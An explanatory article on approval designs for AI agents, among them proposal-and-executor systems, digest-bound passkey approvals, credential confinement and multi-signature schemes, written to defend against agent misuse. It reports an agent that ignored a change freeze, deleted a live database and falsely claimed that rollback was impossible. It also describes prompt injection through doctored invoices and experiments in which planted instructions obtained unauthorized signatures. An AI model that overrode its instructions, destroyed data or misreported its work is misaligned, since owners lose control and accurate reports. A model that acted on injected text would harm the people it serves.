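# AI agents that propose actions for approval

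## What it means for an agent to propose instead of act

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a mailbox, a code repository or a bank account, which it uses to carry out tasks for someone. The term has no settled definition, but *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, uses roughly this one. An agent normally works with its owner's authority, so it can send the emails and make the payments that its owner can.

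Some agents write a *proposal*, a structured description of an action that they request but cannot carry out themselves. An *approver*, usually a person but sometimes a program, accepts or refuses it. If the approver accepts, an *executor*, a separate component that holds the necessary passwords and keys, carries out the action.

### The loop between model and software

A language model produces text. To make it an agent, a developer writes a program around it and gives it a list of tools, each with a name and a description of its arguments. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, documentation for developers who build on the company's Claude models, describes the cycle. The program sends the model the user's request and the list of tools. The model returns a structured block that names a tool and fills in the arguments. The program performs the operation and sends the result back to the model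 before the model writes its next call. The cycle repeats until the model replies without calling a tool. Anthropic writes that the model "never runs anything on its own". For a few tools, such as web search, Anthropic's servers perform the operation instead of the developer's program, but the model still only requests it.

In a limited sense, every agent only proposes. To make a payment, an agent first writes a few lines of text, and no money moves until software turns that text into a payment. Systems differ in what happens in between, and in whether the agent can reach that software.

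### Three designs

Suppose the owner of a small firm asks an agent to pay one vendor 500 dollars for one invoice.

In the simplest design, the agent acts directly. The program around the model holds the firm's banking credential and runs each call as soon as the model writes it. *Authorization you build*, a set of UT Austin lecture slides, reduces this design to one line of code that gives the agent a goal and a live credential. The agent then works out targets, amounts and recipients as it runs. The owner has approved only the goal, and nobody has reviewed the individual payments.

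Alternatively, the agent asks in its own chat and then acts. It writes "Shall I pay the 500 dollars?", the owner types yes, and the agent, which already has the credential, pays. OpenAI builds a similar pause into ChatGPT agent, which asks for confirmation before sensitive steps such as completing a purchase. Such a pause catches many honest misunderstandings. But in a pure chat version, the agent decides whether to ask, words the question and interprets the reply, and nothing outside the agent stops the payment if any of those steps goes wrong. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) recounts a case in which an agent got two confirmations before a destructive reset, both from the person who had requested the reset, who was not the owner.

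The remaining design takes the credential away. The agent submits a proposal, and an executor outside its control carries it out after approval. GitHub, the code-hosting company, ships a version of this for agents that maintain software unattended. According to GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026), the agent runs without access to any secrets, and its proposed changes go into a buffer. After the agent exits, fixed checks restrict the changes to the kinds that the workflow's author allowed, cap their number (at three suggested code edits per run, for example) and remove unwanted content such as web addresses. A separate job with write permission then makes the changes, according to GitHub's *Safe Outputs* documentation. The approver in GitHub's version is a program. Ledger, which makes hardware devices that guard cryptocurrency keys, offers a version in which a person approves. The agent queues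 a payment request without needing the private keys, and the owner later approves or rejects it on the device.

Moving the question to the owner's phone does not by itself turn the chat design into this one. Kodathala and colleagues point out that if the agent still writes the text on the phone, the owner approves a description of the action rather than the action itself.

### One payment, from request to receipt

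Under the third design, the 500-dollar payment goes through these steps. They follow ASU (Agent Step-Up), a reference system that Kodathala and colleagues built for their experiments, with some checks added from the UT Austin slides.

The owner tells the agent to pay the invoice from Harlow Print, an invented vendor. The agent opens the invoice, reads it and submits this:

```
operation:      pay_invoice
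payee:          Harlow Print, account ending 4471
amount:         500.00 USD
invoice:        H-2093
precondition:   invoice H-2093 is unpaid
```

The agent's only credential is a token that lets it submit proposals. The executor first checks that all the fields are present, that the vendor and invoice exist, and that the agent is allowed to request payments. A proposal that fails any of these checks never reaches the owner.

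If the proposal passes, the executor rewrites it in a *canonical form*, one fixed way of writing an action, and computes a short hash of it, the *digest*. It stores the proposal and gives the agent an identifier to use when it returns. The executor sends the approval screen directly to the owner's phone. Trusted code builds the screen from the stored proposal, and any comment from the agent appears in a separate box with a warning that it may be false. The owner reads the payee, amount and invoice number and approves with a fingerprint, and the phone signs a value that depends on the digest.

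When the agent returns with its identifier, the executor checks that the invoice is still unpaid, marks the approval as used and pays. It runs the proposal it stored. If the agent sends a version with a different amount or account, the digests differ and the executor doesn't pay. The process leaves a *receipt*, a signed record of the approval that the firm's accountant could check a year later with little more than the owner's public key.

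The design needs little computing time, and almost all of its burden is the attention it requires from the owner. On a laptop, ASU took about 3.5 milliseconds to process a request of this sort and about as long to verify the approval, excluding network delay and the time the owner spends reading.

### Why take the power away

Models make mistakes while holding real credentials. In July 2025 an agent on Replit, a platform for building software, erased a live database belonging to the business SaaStr. The user had repeatedly ordered a freeze on changes, but the agent ran a destructive update anyway, deleting the records of about 1,200 executives and 1,200 companies. It then reported that a rollback was impossible, but the restore worked. No attacker was involved. The UT Austin slides attribute the loss to several gaps, including that the freeze was only an instruction the model could ignore,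 that one credential gave access to both the test system and the live one, and that no human saw the exact update before it ran. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) attributes it to an over-broad configuration that gave a development task write access to production. The paper also found some form of runtime approval in 15 of 21 production agent systems.

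Agents also read text from strangers, and that text can redirect them. This is called *prompt injection*. It is direct when the user types the malicious instruction, and indirect when the instruction sits in a web page, an email or, in the example, an invoice. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares it with an older attack in which data typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection completely because a database engine handles commands and data differently, and a properly built query keeps them apart. A language model has no such separation. It receives the owner's instruction and the vendor's invoice as one stream of text and predicts what comes next. Training can teach it to favor the owner's instruction, but David C thinks there is a good chance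 that nobody will ever fully solve the problem.

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares the more effective attacks to scams aimed at a customer service worker. To catch them, a filter has to recognize a lie, often without the necessary context. An employer would train the worker and also cap the refunds they can give, and OpenAI likewise recommends both training agents and limiting what they can do. Most of the attacks it knows of against ChatGPT fail because the model refuses. That is real progress, but stopping most attacks is not enough when an agent has access to a bank account.

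Security engineers have long used the term *confused deputy* for a program that someone tricks into misusing its authority. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* tells the "nearly true story" behind the term, from a commercial computing service in the 1970s. A compiler, the program that translates source code, had a license to write files in its own directory so that it could save usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive their debugging output. One user gave the name of the billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system let the compiler open the file because of its license, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records. No single line of code was wrong, but the compiler drew authority from both its own license and the user's request, and had no way to indicate which one it was using.

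An agent with a banking credential is in the compiler's position. Its power to pay comes from the owner, while the account number comes from a document that someone else wrote. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a single token that both identifies a file and permits writing to it. An approval tied to one payment works much the same way, since it both identifies the payment and permits it, and the UT Austin slides describe approval as a short-lived capability. Per-payment approval doesn't make the model any harder to confuse. A redirected agent can still propose paying the wrong account, and the owner has to notice.

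### The cryptography involved

A *hash function* turns data of any length into a fixed-length output, the digest. According to *Cryptographic hash function*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute NIST, two properties matter: nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen digest, and nobody can feasibly find two different inputs with the same digest. Without the second property, an attacker could prepare a harmless payment and a harmful one with identical digests and get approval for both at once. The canonical form is necessary because a hash function works on bytes, so "500" and "500.00" give unrelated digests even though they are the same amount of money.

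A *digital signature* uses a pair of linked keys. The owner signs with the private key, and anyone with the public key can verify who signed and that the data has not changed since, according to NIST's *Digital signature*. If the owner and the executor shared a single secret key instead, either of them could have produced the authentication code, so it would not prove to an outsider which of them did.

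A *nonce* is a value used only once, usually to protect against replayed messages, according to NIST's *Nonce*. If the owner deliberately approves the same action twice, the two approvals must differ, or a copy of the first could be mistaken for the second.

A *passkey* is a key pair on a phone or small security device that the owner unlocks with a fingerprint or PIN, according to the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys. Trail of Bits' *The cryptography behind passkeys* (2025) describes an ordinary login: the website sends a challenge, the device signs it, and the website verifies the signature with the public key it already has. An approval system can compute the challenge from a proposal's digest, so that the owner uses the same fingerprint or PIN to sign one particular payment. However, the device does not display the challenge, so the owner has to rely on whatever the accompanying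 screen shows.

### A two-part test

Kodathala and colleagues offer a two-part test for whether an approval protects anything. An attacker who controls the agent must be unable to produce the approval, and the approval must commit to exactly the action that executes.

Both halves come from experience with people. One comes from phishing, where a victim who types a password and a one-time code into the same fake web page gives the attacker both. The two are supposed to be separate checks, but against that attacker they amount to one. The other half comes from European payment rules of 2018, which tie the code a payer enters to the amount and the payee and void the code if either changes.

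Here, "the agent" includes the model, everything the model has read, its tools, the program around it, the computer it runs on, and any channel it can read or write. The formal definition assumes that the user is honest and that an attacker with realistic computing power controls all of this. Even then, there must be only a negligible chance that any action executes without the user having approved it or covered it with limits signed in advance.

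A "yes" in the agent's chat fails the first test. A one-time code that the owner reads off a phone and types into the chat fails the second, because the agent could attach the code to any payment. The proposal design can pass both tests, but calling a system a proposal design doesn't guarantee that it will. For example, an executor that shares a machine with the agent may look separate on a diagram, but whoever controls that machine may still be able to reach it.

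The test assumes the worst case, in which an attacker fully controls the agent. For an honest mistake like the Replit deletion, the second half of the test matters most, because the user needed to see the exact update. The test is also a minimum, as its proposers acknowledge, since an owner can read an accurate screen and still approve something harmful. The UT Austin slides are stricter on one point, because they tie approval to the state of the world as well as to the action. Suppose the bookkeeper pays invoice H-2093 by check while the approval is pending. The executor could then run exactly the action the owner approved, pass the two-part test, and pay Harlow Print twice.

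### Where the process can fail

Kodathala and colleagues sort failures by whether they occur in what the person sees, what the device signs or what executes afterwards. Following the payment from start to finish gives a slightly longer list of places where failures can occur.

| Stage | How the 500-dollar payment goes wrong | What should prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent prepares the payment | The agent has another route to the money and needs no approval | *Credential confinement*: the keys stay with the executor |
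| The owner's approval takes shape | The approval covers a whole session, or payments in general, and fits other payments too | *Binding*: the approval carries the digest of one action |
| The owner reads the screen | The screen carries the agent's own account of the payment, which omits or misstates something | *Trusted display*: code outside the agent's influence builds the screen from the proposal |
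| The executor pays | A different payment runs (*substitution*), or the invoice is no longer unpaid | The executor runs the stored proposal and checks the preconditions again |
| The approval remains on file | A second payment goes out on the same approval (*replay*) | A nonce, an expiry time and a record of use |
| The owner answers the fortieth request of the day | The owner approves without reading (*approval fatigue*) | Fewer requests, if they are the right ones |

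Cryptography does not help with the last row. Kodathala and colleagues checked ASU with a theorem prover. Their proof that nothing runs without the owner's approval assumes that the owner decides based on the trusted part of the screen.

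## Keeping the power to act out of the agent's reach

An approval step restrains an agent only if the agent cannot perform the action without approval. *Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent that opens a pull request, which is a request to merge its change into a project's main version. A reviewer reads the change and the test results, then decides whether to approve it. But the agent's own process holds the token needed for merging, so the agent can merge before the reviewer answers or after the reviewer refuses.

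Before agents, the person who approved a merge typically also held the login session used to carry it out. Credential confinement ties approval to action again by giving the token only to the executor. Bindschaedler and colleagues describe several ways to do this. An operator can issue a short-lived token that works for one approved change and give it only to the executor. The operator can also block the agent's network access to the merge service, so that every call has to pass through a proxy that checks for approval, or run the agent's tools in a sandbox that cannot read the token and offers a single function for submitting requests.

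Many coding agents run without any of these protections. According to Bindschaedler and colleagues, Claude Code and Cursor restrict file and network access but typically run terminal commands with access to the developer's own credentials. *SUDP* (Yu, Geng and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit of 17,022 agent skills (add-on packages of instructions and code), which found that 520 of them leaked credentials.

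### A merge that depends on its approval

In *Guarded Commits*, the executor, which the paper calls a commit adapter, holds the merge token and uses it only with a valid approval record. A log entry that reads "Alice approved" isn't enough, because it doesn't identify the version she read, the evidence she had or the rules in force at the time.

At the start of each run, a transaction manager outside the agent's control fixes the current version of the approval policy and the current state of the *ledger*, a record of decisions that software can add to but not alter. A plan lists the steps that lead to the merge, including one or more *barriers*, where the workflow stops until someone decides. Each barrier specifies who may decide, what evidence they must see, and whether they may edit the change as well as accept or reject it. When the reviewer decides, the system writes the decision to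 the ledger along with the evidence. The adapter then merges only if four conditions hold:

1. The workflow passed through the right kind of barrier for the path it took. If changes to deployment settings need a security reviewer, an approval from the documentation path does not count. Trusted software records the path, and the model has no say in it.
2. The decision was made under the policy version and ledger state fixed at the start.
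3. The change about to merge matches the hash in the approval record. If the reviewer edited it, only the edited version can merge.
4. If the decision came from an earlier review or an automatic rule, it meets the requirements for reuse.

Reusing an earlier decision requires the same policy version, matching evidence, and proof that the original reviewer's authority is still valid and sufficient for this barrier. For code, matching evidence means the same repository, the same test and analysis results, and the same change after the software has standardized details such as line endings. A near match goes back to a person. When everything matches, the system writes a new ledger record for the new action, which must point to an original decision rather than to another reuse.

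Bindschaedler and colleagues tested the design by replaying 271,035 traces of past human decisions about agent-written code, machine translations for Wikipedia and suggestions from a writing assistant. Wherever a trace included the finished work, replay reproduced its hash. They also ran the path checker on 999 synthetic plans. In some of these, a barrier was missing, was the wrong kind or covered only some paths. The checker judged every plan correctly.

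Reusing earlier answers for exact matches would have skipped only 0.9% of code reviews, because the same change rarely comes up twice. It would have skipped 72% of the writing decisions, but about 38% of the reused answers differed from what the person did. An exact match can miss differences in anything it doesn't compare, and two people who see the same sentence and suggestion may reasonably want different things.

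The study shows that software can build these records from real work, but it did not test whether the design is better than a deployed approval system, such as GitHub's rules for protected branches. None of the traces included proof of the reviewers' credentials, so the researchers could check that part only with invented data. Nobody tried to bypass the adapter, and its guarantee assumes that the agent has no other way to merge.

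### Every route to the effect

The assumption that every route to an effect must pass through the executor is called *complete mediation*. The merge token is only one route. A developer's shell credentials may allow a direct change to the main branch, an automated build job may have its own merge rights, and a bot may act on text that the agent writes in a comment.

*Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) lists families of routes that an executor has to cover, including files, terminal commands, network services, code repositories, stored memory, other agents and software packages. For each family, the paper gives the entry point that the executor guards and a test to check that other routes fail. These tests are easy to neglect, but a test suite that only sends requests through the executor will pass even if the agent can bypass it.

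A hardware device does not guarantee complete mediation either. Sambrook and Sovio (2026), in *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows*, built a system that checks an agent's requests before a hardware device signs them. But ordinary developer tools can send requests straight to the device, skipping every check. Sambrook and Sovio therefore tell operators to use separate keys for people's tools and for the agent, and to keep the configuration for the direct route off any machine the agent can use.

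### Where each value came from

Even when every payment passes through the executor, the agent fills in the fields, and it may have copied the values from an invoice that a stranger wrote. An ordinary format check confirms that an account number has the right number of digits. Santos-Grueiro's system, CXI, also checks whether the source of a value has the authority to set that field.

For each kind of action, a policy separates the fields that affect what happens from those that only carry text. Material that outsiders can write, such as emails, web pages and build logs, can influence a field in the first group only if trusted code extracts a narrow value, validates it and releases it for that field alone. In the paper's example, a build log may supply the path of the file that failed, but it cannot determine which tool runs or mark an approval as granted, even if it contains the word "approved".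 The agent may still quote the log in a comment.

For the payment to Harlow Print, such a policy could accept the invoice number from the invoice once the executor had found that number in the firm's books, but the account number would have to come from the firm's own vendor records.

CXI tracks influence as well as copying. If a tool's name comes from a trusted list but the model picked it because of something in a log, CXI treats the log as the source of the choice. Influence is hard to trace inside a language model. When the operator hosts the model, CXI's reference method generates each protected field separately, using only trusted material and values released for that field. Faster variants block the model's attention to untrusted text but give weaker guarantees. When another company hosts the model, one call extracts facts from the untrusted text, and CXI then fills in the protected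 fields without the raw text. The operator cannot verify what happens inside the hosted model.

*AID-Guard* (2026) connects a similar check to human approval. Its gateway accepts a security-relevant value only if the user approved that exact value on a trusted screen or the gateway can verify where it came from.

In 192 test cases, a format check alone let an unauthorized action through every time, while CXI blocked every unauthorized action and still admitted the legitimate ones. CXI also let through no unauthorized action in 400 coding tasks, but the agent safely completed only 231. In the other 169, the software could not parse the agent's output (73), the output lacked authorization for its effect (61), or it ran but failed at the task (35). These results depend on policies and validators written for the evaluation. A validator that is too permissive would admit a harmful value that met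 the formal requirements.

### Where the approver's key lives

The key that signs approvals needs protection as well as the executor's credential, because an agent that can use the signing key can approve its own proposals. The possible places to keep that key protect it against different break-ins.

| Location of the approver's key | Survives | Fails if |
|---|---|---|
| A file on the agent's machine | Break-ins elsewhere, such as on the executor's server | The agent or an intruder can read the file |
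| A server | Compromise of the agent's machine | An intruder controls the server or the approver's login |
| A passkey on a phone | Compromise of the agent's machine, and theft of the server's data | An intruder controls the phone's passkey |
| A hardware key store | Attempts to copy the key, even from the computer it is attached to | An intruder can get the device to sign |
| Several people's separate devices | Compromise of fewer people than must sign | Enough signers are compromised or collude |

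Storing the approval key in a file is the weakest option, and it is easy to do by accident. Wang (2026), in *Approval Laundering*, designed a protocol that never passes the key to the agent, but acknowledges that the prototype stored it in a file that the agent's user account could read.

Yu and colleagues' SUDP protocol uses the phone to protect both secrets. The executor, which the paper calls a custodian, stores the owner's passwords and tokens in encrypted form. The agent writes an ordinary request with a placeholder where the password would go. The executor turns the request into a precise description of the operation, which the owner's device displays. If the owner approves, one use of the passkey both signs that operation and produces a key that unlocks the stored secrets. The executor verifies the signature, unlocks the password, makes the call and returns only the result to the agent.

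Under SUDP, a thief who copies the executor's disk gets encrypted data that is useless without the owner's passkey. With an ordinary password vault, the server can usually decrypt the secrets without the owner present. During an approved call, however, malicious code running inside SUDP's executor can read the decrypted secrets from memory. Yu and colleagues suggest running the executor on specialized hardware that protects memory. The phone must also verify the executor's public key when it sends the unlocking key across the internet, or an impostor could receive the unlocking key. Yu and colleagues prove the protocol's security on paper, under stated assumptions, and leave machine-checked verification for later.

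### What a hardware key store adds

A hardware key store is a device or chip that creates a private key and never releases it. It may be a smart card, a *hardware security module* in a data center, or a *trusted platform module* (TPM), a chip found in many computers. Software sends data to the device and gets back a signature. Software vaults offer less protection, according to Sambrook and Sovio, because the key enters the computer's memory whenever a program uses it.

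Keeping the key inside the device prevents theft but not misuse. A redirected agent with an open session can ask the device to sign the wrong document without copying the key. This is another case of the confused deputy problem, with the device in the role of the compiler.

Sambrook and Sovio put four layers of checks in front of the device. The agent must be registered, and it gets a short session with a limit on signatures. Fixed rules then restrict the agent's tools and check the document's hash against one the operator registered before the agent read anything. A language model judges whether the request fits the operator's original instruction. If the operator registered no hash, a person must approve the signature.

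The experiments measured the hardware's contribution separately from that of the checks. With the key in hardware and the other layers off, planted instructions led to an unauthorized signature in 18 of 108 trials. In another 36 trials, with the key in an ordinary file, the agent exposed it 8 times. Overall, the attacks succeeded in 18.1% of these trials across three models. With all the layers on, no attack succeeded in 144 trials, and the system blocked none of the legitimate tasks that the models attempted.

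The baseline is probably higher than it would be in normal use, because the researchers told the models to follow all instructions and left out a fourth model that refused almost every attack. The zero is more dependable, because the system compared hashes and there was no key file to read. It applies to documents that the operator could specify in advance. A separate test of other requests also recorded zero, but the requests for human approval timed out. This shows that unapproved requests don't run, but not whether a person would have refused them. The language-model judge was no substitute, because it blocked none of 60 substitutions when the wrong document had a plausible name.

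### Requiring several signatures

Requiring several people to sign protects against the loss of any one key. In the simpler version, each approver has a key and the executor counts valid signatures. *counter-sign* (2026), an individual proposal for an internet standard, works this way. The coordinating server holds none of the approvers' keys, so someone who steals the server's key cannot forge their approvals. *EP Authorization Receipts* (2026), another such proposal, lets a policy set how many approvers must sign for each class of action.

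The alternative is *threshold signing*, which divides the power of one key among several parties. *Threshold Authorization Without Threshold Signatures* (Porechna, 2026) states the usual guarantee that if *t* of *n* parties must approve, fewer than *t* compromised parties can neither authorize an action nor learn the secret. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) describes a design in which the agent can hold one share, because one share is not enough to sign. KITA, a scheme by Zheng and Zhang that Wang discusses, keeps the shares outside the model's process and tolerates a compromised minority of reviewers.

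A system that requires two approvals needs basic checks that both signatures are real and come from different people. Otherwise, one person's approval could be enough. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) tested a verifier with three registered signers. The verifier rejected requests with too few signatures, rejected a real signature paired with a forged one in all 1,000 trials, and did not count the same person twice.

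People can also mistake a signing threshold for human approval. *ChainIT Transaction Truth* (2026) gives the example of a company that requires two officers to approve a transfer, while a group of machines holds the shares of the signing key. The officers may hold no key shares, and the machines have no authority to decide for the company. A transfer is valid only if both officers approve it and enough machines take part in signing.

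A claim can be false even if several signers have approved it. *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (2026) tested how models respond to signed claims when some signers are compromised. When one signature was enough, Claude's rate of choosing an action based on a false claim rose from 0% to 40% with one compromised signer. When two signatures were required, the rate rose only when both signers were compromised, to 33.3%. Another model, Nemotron, proposed protected actions in 40 to 50% of the trials in several conditions where no valid proof of the false claim could exist. An executor therefore has to verify the signatures itself, regardless of the model's output.

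Two signatures do not guarantee two independent judgments, because both reviewers might rely on the same misleading evidence, or one might defer to the other. *Guarded Commits* handles only one decision-maker per barrier, and Bindschaedler and colleagues list reviewer independence and conflicts of interest among the problems to solve before extending it.

### What it costs

The cryptography is usually fast. SUDP added 0.76 milliseconds to a call in tests that simulated the passkey in software and left out the owner's time. Hardware can be much slower. In Sambrook and Sovio's system, a request took about 10 milliseconds with a software stand-in for the key store and about 350 with a real TPM, and the language-model judge added roughly another second. When 20 agents shared the TPM, the average wait reached 31 seconds and 67 of 100 calls failed, mostly because sessions expired while requests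 waited for the chip. These delays are tolerable for signing an occasional software release but not for rapid trading. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agents in commerce, warns that multiple signatures and hardware modules may both be too slow for such trading. CXI's hosted version took 9 to 15 seconds per request because it makes separate calls to read the text and fill in the fields.

Integration takes work that the latency figures don't measure. SUDP lets an agent keep making its usual calls, but someone has to describe each type of call fully enough that no important field is left out of the approval. For CXI, Santos-Grueiro audited policies covering 24 kinds of action and 149 fields, with 141 tests for the validators. The first audit found 18 gaps, half of them severe, including harmful kinds of content classified as ordinary data and approvals accepted as plain text. Santos-Grueiro fixed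 them, but each new tool brings more fields to classify, and a mistake may go unnoticed until someone exploits it.

People also lose some convenience. A coding agent without the developer's credentials can no longer publish a fix overnight unless someone has authorized it beforehand. With two-person approval, work has to wait if either approver is asleep. Because SUDP uses the passkey to unlock the stored secrets, an owner who deletes their only passkey loses access to those secrets.

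## Binding an approval to one exact action

Once only the executor can make payments, the scope of the owner's approval determines what it pays. If the executor records only that the owner approved paying a vendor, that record matches a payment of any amount to any vendor.

European payment law addressed the same problem in 2018 with *dynamic linking*, which ties a payer's code to the amount and the payee, so a thief who captures the code for one payment cannot use it for another. Under Delegated Regulation 2018/389, as Kodathala and colleagues summarize it, the payer must also see both details while authenticating.

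Amount and payee are most of what matters in a bank transfer, but emails, file deletions and changes to access rights depend mostly on other details. Even a payment of the right amount to the right vendor settles the wrong debt if it carries the wrong invoice number. Kodathala and colleagues therefore extend the rule to every argument of an action. This requires the system to reduce any action, however long, to one short value that a phone can sign.

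### The 500-dollar payment in ASU

ASU, a system by Kodathala and colleagues, first turns the agent's call into a *descriptor*. This is a typed record of the tool, the kind of effect (such as pay, send or delete), every argument, every recipient, the owner, the agent, the session, and the times of issue and expiry. The descriptor does not include the agent's own explanation.

The executor then writes the descriptor in canonical form. ASU uses the JSON Canonicalization Scheme, a published standard that sorts fields by name, removes optional spaces, and fixes how to write text and numbers. Shortened to the fields that matter here, the payment to Harlow Print becomes one line:

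```
{"account":"...4471","amount":"500.00","currency":"USD","invoice":"H-2093","tool":"pay_invoice"}
```

The executor applies SHA-256, a widely used hash function, to get the digest:

```
h1 = SHA-256(canonical descriptor)
```

It stores the descriptor and gives the agent an identifier for the pending request, which we can call id1. The agent receives nothing else. The executor also picks a nonce, n1, and computes the challenge that the phone will sign:

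```
c1 = SHA-256(canonical form of {
       tag:          "ASU-APPROVAL-v2",
       digest:       h1,
       approval_id:  id1,
       nonce:        n1,
       grant_digest: null })
```

The tag marks the data as an ASU approval. The identifier and nonce tie the signature to this request, so it is not valid for a later request for the same payment. The last field holds a digest of the limits if the owner also grants a standing permission, and is otherwise empty.

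The challenge, c1, goes straight from the executor's approval page to the owner's phone. When the owner approves, the passkey signs c1 and the address of the website that requested the signature. The executor checks the signature against the owner's registered public key, checks the website address, and confirms that the owner unlocked the passkey with a fingerprint or PIN. It keeps the signed data as the receipt. When the agent submits id1, the executor marks the approval as used and runs the stored descriptor.

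Now suppose that the account number changes after the owner has approved:

```
{"account":"...8820","amount":"500.00","currency":"USD","invoice":"H-2093","tool":"pay_invoice"}

h2 = SHA-256(this descriptor),  and h2 ≠ h1
```

If the agent submits this version, the executor computes h2, finds that it does not match h1, and runs nothing. The owner's signature is also not valid for the new payment, because it covers c1, which depends on h1.

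Binding guarantees only that the approved payment is the one that runs, so it does not protect against a change that is already in the agent's original request. If the agent writes account 8820 into that request, perhaps because it read a doctored invoice, then h2 is the digest from the start. The phone signs a challenge that contains h2, every check succeeds, and the money goes to the wrong account.

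Because the executor runs its stored copy, the agent cannot alter the payment after approval, even without the digest comparison. The signature is more useful to people who do not want to rely on the executor. ASU also lets another system, such as a payment service, carry out the action. In that mode, the executor issues a short-lived signed token containing the digest, the intended recipient, an expiry time and a token identifier, and the other system verifies the token before acting.

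### Why joining the fields is not enough

If the challenge were computed by the simpler method of joining its fields end to end and hashing the result, two different requests could produce the same digest. For example, a request with the identifier "12" and the nonce "3" and a request with the identifier "1" and the nonce "23" would both be hashed as "123". A signature on one request would then be valid for the other.

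SHA-256 has no weakness here. The information about where one field ends and the next begins disappeared before the hashing started. A structured encoding keeps it:

```
{"approval_id":"12","nonce":"3"}
{"approval_id":"1","nonce":"23"}
```

These lines differ, and so do their digests. JSON puts an escape character before any quotation mark in a value, so a value cannot imitate the boundary between two fields. An encoding that never gives two different inputs the same output is *injective*. Kodathala and colleagues list ambiguous challenges among their twelve attacks on approval systems, and ASU prevents this one by encoding the challenge as a JSON object with a fixed set of fields.

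### What canonical form must settle

If a canonical form is too fine, the same action can get two digests, and the executor will refuse a payment that the owner approved, which is annoying but safe. A form that is too coarse can give two different actions the same digest, so that approval of one covers the other. Sorting the fields and removing spaces avoids only the simplest mismatches. Most of the work is deciding when two values mean the same thing, which depends on the kind of value.

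For example, the paths `reports/../payroll/list.csv` and `payroll/list.csv` lead to the same file, so ASU converts every path to its full form. It also follows symbolic links, which are file system entries that point to other files, but only when the executor runs on the machine where it will carry out the action, because the same link could point to something different on another machine.

For web addresses, ASU keeps the scheme, host, port and path, and rejects any address that contains a username. It converts email addresses to lower case and puts international domain names into one standard encoding. It treats a terminal command as a list of separate arguments, because the meaning of spaces and quotation marks in a single string depends on the shell. All of these rules discard detail, which is safe only if that detail cannot change what happens. Lower-casing an email address, for instance,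 relies on mail providers treating `Anna@` and `anna@` as the same mailbox. Nearly all do, although the email standards allow the two to be different mailboxes.

The same action can produce different digests in different programming languages because they store and print fractions differently. Kodathala and colleagues found this problem in the toolkit that implements Microsoft's approval design. The toolkit writes fractional numbers the way Python does, and three of five sample numbers would have produced a different digest in a verifier written in another language. The mismatch is safe in that the verifier would reject a genuine approval rather than accept a false one, but it undermines the idea that anyone can check an approval. Under HARP, a proposed approval protocol for coding agents, developers should avoid such numbers and write precise values as text. Even then, someone has to set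 the number of decimal places.

If the executor does not recognize an argument, it could still include it in the digest and keep the binding intact. But the spending rules and the approval screen would mishandle the argument if, for example, it added a second recipient under an unfamiliar name. ASU therefore gives each tool a closed list of typed arguments and denies any call with an argument not on the list. A call may contain only one amount and one currency, and the executor never adds amounts together. If a tool has no such list, every call to it needs approval, and the approval screen shows a warning.

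JSON allows some ambiguous input. *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026) requires every verifier to reject any object that repeats a field name. Some programs keep the first value and others keep the last, so an approval screen and a payment system could accept the same signature but read different amounts. Verifiers must also reject broken character codes, nesting more than 64 levels deep, fractional numbers, and integers above 2^53 − 1 (about nine quadrillion), which many programs silently round. Schrock's example, a wire transfer of 2.4 million dollars, gives the amount as text.

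### The proof and its assumptions

Kodathala and colleagues checked ASU with Tamarin, a theorem prover for security protocols. For each statement, or *lemma*, Tamarin tries to prove that it holds in every possible run of the protocol or to find a run that breaks it. The attacker in the model controls the agent completely, sees everything the executor returns and every signature the phone makes, and can send any message in any number of sessions, but cannot break the cryptography.

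The researchers wrote 53 lemmas about ASU and six weaker designs, and all 53 had the expected result. Many were expected to fail, because the researchers wanted to confirm that each part of the design was necessary. The proof for ASU rests on three assumptions. When the researchers removed these one at a time, Tamarin found an attack in each case.

| Assumption | What goes wrong without it | What still holds |
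|---|---|---|
| The owner decides from the trusted part of the screen | The agent's comment describes a small payment, the owner believes it, and a large one runs | The passkey signed the digest of the payment that ran |
| The approval page is honest | The page shows one payment and has the phone sign the challenge for another | The passkey signed the digest of the payment that ran |
| Only the owner can register the owner's first passkey | The agent registers a passkey of its own and approves its own proposals | Each approval leads to at most one execution |

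Engineers can do the most about the last assumption. ASU accepts an owner's first passkey only with a one-time token delivered to the owner by a separate route. The executor serves the approval page, so the agent can't tamper with it, but an intruder who took over the page could still mislead the owner. No technical measure can make the owner base the decision on the right part of the screen.

The proof needs only one of these assumptions, secure registration, to show that the owner's passkey signed the digest of whatever ran, but it needs all three to show that the owner approved what ran.

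The weaker designs affect these guarantees differently. When the owner approves a whole session, the signature is not tied to any one action, and both guarantees fail. When the agent writes the text on the approval screen, the phone still signs the right digest, but the owner may have approved a false description. When the owner and the executor share a secret key instead of using the passkey, the design keeps every property in the comparison except the ability to prove to an outsider who approved.

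The Tamarin proof covers only a model of the protocol, so ordinary tests have to cover the roughly 5,600 lines of Python that implement it. The model also assumes that two different actions never have the same canonical form. If ASU's rules for paths or email addresses gave the same form to two actions with different effects, the proof would not reveal it.

### Other proposed formats

Developers have proposed several formats for bound approvals, and most use the same elements as ASU. Kodathala and colleagues claim no originality for their format and name two earlier designs as the closest to it: SUDP, which uses the owner's passkey to unlock stored passwords, and Microsoft's ADR 0030.

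ADR 0030 is an architecture decision record, a short document explaining one design choice, that Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit project accepted in June 2026. According to Kodathala and colleagues, it specifies a digest of the whole action in the same canonical JSON as ASU, an approval that the executor uses up when it acts, refusal whenever a check fails, and a log whose entries are linked by hashes. It does not let a language model's output count as human approval. They ran the implementation and judged it the strongest outside design they tested. When they changed an action after approval, the digests no longer matched and the toolkit refused to run it. The main difference from ASU is that the approver does not sign the action, so an outsider checking what someone approved has to trust the records of whoever runs the toolkit.

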